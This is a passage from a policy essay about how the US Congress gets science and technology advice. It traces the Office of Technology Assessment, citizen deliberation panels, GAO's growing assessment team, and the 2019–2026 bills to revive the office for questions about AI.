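The evidence for the framework came from water management, agricultural research, El Niño forecasts and fisheries, not from legislatures. Unlike a farmer deciding when to plant, members of Congress have partisan reasons to reject advice. Another weakness is that Cash and colleagues say that the thresholds exist but not where they lie, so after any failure an analyst can decide that one of the three must have fallen short. The framework is more useful as a checklist for designing an advisory body than for predicting which body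 will succeed.

Guston took up the design question in "Insights from the Office of Technology Assessment and Other Assessment Experiences", a chapter of Morgan and Peha's book. Later chapters consider six ways for Congress to get advice. Three would expand existing sources: the agencies that serve Congress, the National Academies, or the fellowships that place scientists in congressional offices. The others are a small organization that would contract out its studies, a dedicated office inside Congress, and an outside group working only for Congress. In principal-agent terms, the six are possible agents, and they would differ in how closely Congress, the principal, could monitor them. An office inside Congress would hear members' questions early, while the National Academies had more standing among scientists but, as OTA's defenders pointed out, often took longer.

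### Neutral between parties, but not between values

All of these arrangements leave the work to experts. Richard Sclove objected to that in *Reinventing Technology Assessment* (Sclove 2010). He founded the Loka Institute, a nonprofit that advocates giving the public more say over science and technology. Guston was one of three peer reviewers of the full report. Sclove respected OTA's work and thought Congress had got good value for its money, but argued that the agency had encouraged a misleading belief that policy analysis can be objective.

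Sclove's reasoning is clearest in a shorter version, *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. OTA routinely asked how a technology would affect economic growth, efficiency, health, the environment and national security. Sclove asked why it did not as regularly examine effects on job satisfaction, parenting, or companies' power over their workers. Any such list reflects a judgment about what matters. Sclove accepted that no analyst can avoid making one, but he criticized OTA for not saying that it had.

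Guston concedes much of this in his own theory. In 2001 he wrote that science "is not devoid of values" even before anyone politicizes it. When he called OTA neutral, he meant that either party could use its reports, not that they were free of values. An evenly divided board could overlook a value that both parties share, such as economic growth.

This criticism has limits, because values affect the choice of questions for an assessment much more than its findings. For example, people's opinions of employers do not affect whether a polygraph can identify dishonest job applicants. An agency that works for Congress also has to take most of its questions from Congress. Russell Peterson's list of priorities had already caused trouble there, and a list of neglected social values would probably have caused at least as much.

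### Citizen panels and ECAST

Sclove's remedy was participatory technology assessment, in which lay citizens deliberate alongside experts. The best-known method is the Danish consensus conference, for which the Danish Board of Technology recruits about 15 laypeople who roughly reflect the country's population. They read and discuss balanced material, question experts and interest groups at a public forum, then write their own advisory findings and present them at a press conference in the parliament building. According to Issues in Science and Technology, conferences in the late 1980s influenced the Danish parliament to limit genetic screening in hiring and insurance.

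An American version took place in 2008, coordinated by the Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University, which Guston directed. It brought together 74 laypeople from six states to consider technologies that could greatly enhance human abilities. They met in person on two weekends and, in between, held nine two-hour sessions online. The share who expected the benefits to exceed the risks fell from 82 to 66 percent, a net change of about a dozen people. Panels at five of the six sites put treating disease ahead of research on enhancement.

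Sclove argued that citizens have a democratic right to a say in such decisions, and that laypeople discuss values more openly than experts do and know things from daily life that experts miss. Boston's panel on the chemicals found in people's bodies, for example, suggested in 2006 that the data could help companies develop safer substitutes. A later article in an environmental health journal described this as an important idea that experts had not raised before. Sclove also expected panels, at 2 to 12 months each, to be quicker and cheaper than OTA's studies. The 2008 forum cost roughly $500,000, while an OTA study cost $700,000 to $1.4 million in 2010 dollars. That comparison somewhat understates the cost of panels, because they also need sound expert material to read, which costs money to produce.

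He also claimed that a panel indicates what the public will think once a technology is in wide use. This is doubtful, since most people will never spend two weekends and nine evenings on the subject and their opinions may develop quite differently from the panel's.

Sclove and others founded ECAST (Expert and Citizen Assessment of Science and Technology) to organize such panels. The partners included Sclove's institute, the Museum of Science in Boston, the Woodrow Wilson Center and Guston's research consortium at Arizona State. They placed the network outside government. Sclove thought Congress knew almost nothing about the method, and that the staff of any new congressional office would remember what had happened to OTA and avoid experiments.

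The main objection is that legislators may not use what the citizens produce. David Rejeski of the Wilson Center admitted in the preface to Sclove's report that public engagement had had "little practical impact on decision-making". For example, the organizers of the 2008 forum briefed Congress, and the forum may have influenced wording in a 2009 Senate bill on nanotechnology research that called for "deliberative public input" in decisions. That influence would have promoted more forums, but there is no sign that Congress took up what the participants thought about human enhancement.

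Sclove also cited an editorial in *Nature* suggesting that citizen deliberation might have helped the government avoid spending $9 billion on the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste site in Nevada. The example better supports the opposing view, because Congress already knew that Nevada opposed the site when it overrode the state's formal veto in 2002 and let the project go ahead.

Guston's theory helps explain the difficulty, although it also weakens the case for ECAST, a network he helped to lead. When no committee has asked a question, nobody in Congress is waiting for the answer. Members can also reply that voters elected them, not the panel, to weigh such matters. A panel is more likely to influence a decision when the body responsible for that decision commissions it, as NASA did when it had ECAST run a citizen assessment of its asteroid plans.

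### Assessment without a center, 2015

Twenty years after OTA closed, Sadowski and Guston surveyed what had replaced it. They found government agencies, nonprofits and universities doing technology assessment, but so loosely connected that they could not "even be called a network". GAO had produced only seven assessments since 2002, though its team has since grown to more than 100 people, according to *Returning Science and Technology Assessment to Congress* in Issues in Science and Technology. The Federal Trade Commission held workshops and wrote reports on privacy. In 2014, a presidential council reviewed the privacy implications of big data in 90 days, far faster than OTA usually worked, but it answered to the president rather than Congress.

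The closest substitute was the National Academies, which published 200 to 300 reports a year and had hired many of OTA's senior people. ECAST was only "marginally institutionalized". Guston disclosed that he was a principal in ECAST and director of one of the university centers in the survey, and Sadowski had worked for one of its media projects. Despite these ties, the survey does not inflate the importance of these groups, which counts in its favor.

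The advantage Sadowski and Guston saw in this arrangement was that no single method could crowd out the rest. But nobody decided which subjects needed study or made sure that the results reached anyone. Groups clustered around privacy, free speech, bioethics and nanotechnology, so a technology outside those areas might get little attention, and no organization was responsible for noticing the gap.

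They saw no prospect of a new office serving both parties and both houses until the political climate changed significantly. They also blamed a national tendency to treat innovation as good in itself, but called their account of the causes educated speculation. Some evidence supports the part about partisanship. The Belfer Center (2026) argues that as the parties moved apart, congressional committees used information more for partisan combat and less for working out policy, and so wanted less expertise. The House held about a third as many hearings in 2014 as in an average year of the 1970s, and party leaders took over decisions that committees used to make. If a few leaders now make the decisions, a new office would face less of the pressure that kept OTA neutral, and fewer committees would need its reports.

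## Proposals to rebuild the office for AI, 2019 to 2026

Since OTA closed, GAO has taken on more of its work than any other part of Congress. GAO ran a pilot technology assessment in 2002 and hired its first chief scientist in 2008, but the work stayed small until January 2019, when GAO created a separate team, Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics. According to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025), the team grew from 49 people in 2019 to a projected 175 in 2025, roughly the size of OTA.

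The team can answer some questions informally within 24 hours. It writes two-page "Spotlights" on new technologies in about three months, and it does full assessments that set out policy options, as OTA's did. By early 2025 it had published 53 Spotlights and 32 full assessments.

Much of its recent work concerns AI. In 2023 and 2024 GAO experts advised eight committees and five members' offices on 17 draft bills about AI and related subjects. They helped one committee's staff continuously for six months before the committee voted on several AI bills. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026) lists 44 finished and current assessments since 2019, eight with AI in the title. Those eight cover medicine, drug development, natural hazards, cybersecurity, and the training, commercial development and environmental effects of generative AI. The cybersecurity assessment began in May 2026 and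 is scheduled to end that year, according to EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity*, an entry in a database shared by parliamentary technology assessment offices. That would be much faster than OTA usually worked. No title on the list concerns whether safety tests of the most capable AI models are reliable.

### Money and bills, 2019 to 2025

While GAO was expanding, some members of Congress were trying to bring back OTA itself. The 1972 statute is still in force, so the office needs only money to reopen. The House's draft spending bill for fiscal 2020 included $6 million for it, but the Senate took the money out (Duffany 2025, *Bring back the OTA*).

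In October 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit chartered by Congress, reported on the scientific help that CRS and GAO gave. It found gaps in four areas: consultation, short and medium-length reports, contacts with outside experts, and horizon scanning (looking for technologies that will matter later). The academy considered a new agency but recommended strengthening the existing ones and adding a small advisory office, which Congress did not create. When Congress asked in 2024 about the gaps, GAO, assessing its own work, replied that it had "substantially closed" them.

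In 2019, Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to rename OTA the Congressional Office of Technology and change how it worked. LegiScan's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2019) lists 51 Democratic sponsors and one Republican, and shows that the bill died in committee. Takano tried again with 32 sponsors in 2022 and 11 in 2023, all Democrats, but neither bill advanced. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, led the Senate version in 2023, but his staff said in 2025 that he would not sponsor another. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats again asked for $6 million.

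The fall in sponsors is surprising because ChatGPT came out between the second bill and the third, and Congress was suddenly talking a lot about AI. Sponsor counts partly reflect how hard a bill's author looks for sponsors, but they offer little evidence that interest in AI had turned into support for a new office.

### The bill of October 2026

On October 29, 2026, Takano introduced H.R. 10946, the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act. Its cosponsors were Democrats Don Beyer, Sean Casten and Bill Foster and Republican Jay Obernolte of California. Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*, reported the bill's main terms. The office would have to answer questions within two weeks. It could take on scientists and engineers on leave from universities, industry or research groups for up to one year. It would report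 on scientific and technical trends of national importance, and coordinate with GAO and CRS to avoid duplicating work. The bill specifies no funding.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act*, the office would also do longer, more comprehensive assessments, and both parties would help govern it.

The bill had about two months to pass before the end of the Congress, when unfinished bills lapse. By November 19, its supporters were asking congressional leaders for money in the next Congress, without waiting for the bill to pass. The November election may help them. FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'* (2026) describes Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, as the expected leader of the House Science Committee, a post that goes to the majority party. But Democrats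 also held the House in 2019, when the Senate removed the $6 million.

A rival design appeared in July 2026 in the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026). The draft bill would create an Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor, similar to what the National Academy of Public Administration had recommended. The advisor would come from either CRS or GAO's science team, and the deputy from the other. Any member or committee could ask for an assessment, and the office would help committees hire technical staff. Federal agencies would have to give it information on request unless a law forbade it. This power would address a complaint from the 1960s that Congress learned about federal programs only from the people who ran them.

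### A new office or a larger GAO

Outside Congress, reviving OTA has support on the left and the right. Moran's *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (2026) and Tudor's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* (2026) made the case in left-leaning magazines. The free-market R Street Institute published *Coalition Letter* (2026), a joint appeal by several organizations and individual experts.

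The letter argues that Congress relies for its facts about AI on what AI companies and executive agencies choose to tell it, even though it is supposed to check them. The companies have thousands of researchers, and the agencies have the national laboratories. Members have to decide whether to override state AI laws and how to control exports of chips and models. Those decisions depend on what AI systems can do, whether safety evaluations are reliable and whether companies can evade controls.

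In the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026), Kate Kohn gives the example of AI companies' lobbyists offering draft bills to members of Congress. Under one draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A member without technical staff could hardly tell whether anyone can forecast such harm before a model's release, or how often models would meet this condition.

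GAO responds that it already offers nearly all of this. Its fastest replies take a day, compared with two weeks under H.R. 10946, and it has more scientists than a new office could afford. GAO's 2026 staff budget is about $221,000 per employee. At that rate, the $6 million Democrats requested in 2025 would pay for 27 people and the $20 million the coalition wants would pay for 90, with nothing left for offices or contractors. A new quick-answer service would also revive the charge of duplication that hurt OTA in 1995, and the charge would be more justified this time.

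Supporters of a new office reply that GAO is still mainly an audit agency. In 1995 Senator Grassley pointed out that 58 percent of OTA's staff had doctorates, mostly in fields GAO lacked. GAO's science team has 42 people with doctorates, about a quarter of its projected staff. The team also reaches few members. In 2024 it gave more than 90 consultations to over a dozen committees and just over 20 members or their staff, about 4 percent of Congress. Missouri's Science Notes program served 43 percent of the state's legislature in two years. Members of Congress can also ask CRS, so the comparison is not entirely fair, but it suggests that few of them take technical questions to GAO. GAO has begun to assign senior officials as "ambassadors" to members who do not lead committees.

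The president nominates GAO's head, a point Jack Brooks raised as an objection in 1972. Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute told Duffany that the larger question in 2025 was whether GAO could stay independent of the White House. GAO's longtime head was then about to retire, and in April 2026 the agency had an acting head.

GAO's budget is a weaker argument for a new office than it first appears. In 2025 House Republicans proposed to cut it by 49 percent, and GAO's head warned that this would force the agency to curtail its science work. The cut did not happen, and GAO's appropriation stayed at $811.9 million in 2026. But rising costs are shrinking its staff, and its 2027 request would support 10 percent fewer people than it had in late 2024. Schuman wants technology assessment to have its own line in the budget. That would stop GAO's leaders from trimming it to protect their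 audits, but it would also let Congress end it by deleting that line, as it did with OTA.

On balance, a governing board of members of Congress from both parties is a better reason for a separate office than expertise. The members would have a stake in the office's work and could defend it. GAO could not easily copy such a board, but it could hire more experts if it had more money.

### Goldman on trust and demand

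Erica Goldman, who works for the Federation of American Scientists and supports the revival, doubts that a board is enough. In the federation's *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), she argues that OTA won the trust of both parties but closed because too few members of Congress used it. Winning that trust took most of a decade. It was tested in 1984, when the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw its paper on missile defense and OTA refused. Four years later, the Associated Press called the agency a "nonpartisan player" in a headline.

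Using the terms of Guston and his co-authors, Goldman writes that OTA "earned credibility and legitimacy but never salience". In this view, a new office needs trust and demand from the start, so that members bring their questions early and keep coming back.

The diagnosis fits much of the history, but "never" is too strong. OTA's work was often salient to the committee chairs who had asked for it, but seldom to a new member with a vote next week. So a new office needs users across Congress more than it needs extra requests from the same few committees.

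Trust and demand may also conflict, and Goldman cites the trade-offs that Guston and his co-authors described in 2003. An office that answers everybody quickly will make more mistakes, and a few conspicuous ones in its first years could deprive it of the trust that OTA took so long to build.

### Guston's findings applied to the bill

Any assessment of H.R. 10946 based on Guston's published work is an inference, and he may judge the bill differently. The market model from his state study suggests judging demand by what legislatures pay for, and H.R. 10946 provides no money. Congress normally leaves funding to a separate spending bill, but because OTA's statute never lapsed, reviving the office depends on the spending bill.

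The bill may still raise demand for assessments if it lets every member request them. Takano's previous version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023), allowed this and also invited members to an annual meeting where they could propose subjects to the Board. If H.R. 10946 keeps those provisions, it will correct the limit on requests that left OTA with so few supporters in 1995.

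Jones, Guston and Branscomb recommended that state legislators have their own nonpartisan source of advice to weigh against biased outside sources. A Congressional Office of Technology would give members of Congress the same. Bringing in university scientists for a year would also address the complaint that universities were hard to reach, much as the state fellowships do.

Experts on leave from industry are a harder case. Many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for companies that Congress may regulate. Suppose an engineer spends a year at the office, helps answer a question about mandatory safety audits, and then returns to a company that would have to undergo them. In principal-agent terms, the office would know this agent's interests but might not be able to check the agent's work. The office could require such experts to disclose their ties, keep them off questions that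 affect their employers, and pair them with permanent staff. It could also exclude them, but then it might know less about the newest systems than lobbyists do. The Tech CONNECT draft has a similar weakness because it provides for industry leaders to contribute to monthly briefings but doesn't require contributions from their critics.

The designs differ most in how they make the office accountable to both parties. OTA's evenly divided board gave each party a reason to tolerate the agency. The 2023 bill would have strengthened this arrangement by having the majority and minority leaders appoint the Board jointly. It also would have required the office to do equal numbers of assessments for each party, as far as practicable. If Democrats asked for 30 studies in a year and Republicans for 10, strict equality would allow only 10 for each, and the office might start soliciting Republican requests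 so it could do more of the Democratic ones.

The Tech CONNECT draft would not create a board. The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate, who normally belong to their chamber's majority party, would have to appoint the advisor without regard to party. But either chamber could remove the advisor by its own resolution, so a party that controlled one chamber could dismiss an advisor whose findings it disliked. By Bimber's reasoning, the advisor would have less incentive than OTA had to be neutral and more incentive to please the majority.

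Neither proposal appears to include a role for citizens. In 2020 Schuman and Zach Graves recommended that a new office adapt participatory methods from technology assessment offices abroad. Both signed the coalition's 2026 letter, which does not mention such methods. The letter is about restarting the office quickly, and citizen panels take time. But deciding whether to override state AI laws partly means deciding who should bear which risks, and experts have no special authority on that. A congressional office could also give a citizen panel the official audience that ECAST lacked.

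### Two weeks and depth

Fast answers are useful for AI because models change within months, and a study on OTA's old schedule could describe systems that nobody uses any more. Two weeks is enough to explain whether a bill's definition of an advanced model would cover a small company, or to summarize what researchers know about detecting AI-generated images.

Two weeks is not enough time to find out something that nobody outside the AI companies knows. To judge whether safety evaluations are reliable, an office might need access to unreleased models, its own tests, and time to hear from people who disagree about the results. A two-week answer would be thin assessment in Guston's terms, because it could only report what others say, and much of the evidence would come from the companies themselves.

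Working quickly also means skipping the steps that protected OTA. The 2023 bill let staff give quick briefings and technical help without review by the Board, which makes sense because twelve legislators cannot approve every memo. But answers produced in two weeks would also lack an advisory panel, as OTA's damaging 1984 paper on missile defense did. The office could limit the risk by stating how sure it is, naming the evidence it did not have time to check, and correcting errors publicly.

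Short answers may also crowd out long studies. If each of the 535 members of Congress asked one question a year, and one expert spent the full two weeks on each, the answers would occupy about 23 of the 27 people whom $6 million would pay for. With $20 million, the office could do both kinds of work, provided its director kept the daily requests from taking staff time needed for the long studies.

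Long studies and quick answers can support each other. An office with a long study of AI safety testing under way could draw on it for quick answers and revise the study as models changed. The 2023 bill allowed for something like this by having the office share preliminary findings. The office would need permanent staff, however, because an expert on a one-year leave would be gone before a study of OTA's usual length was finished.
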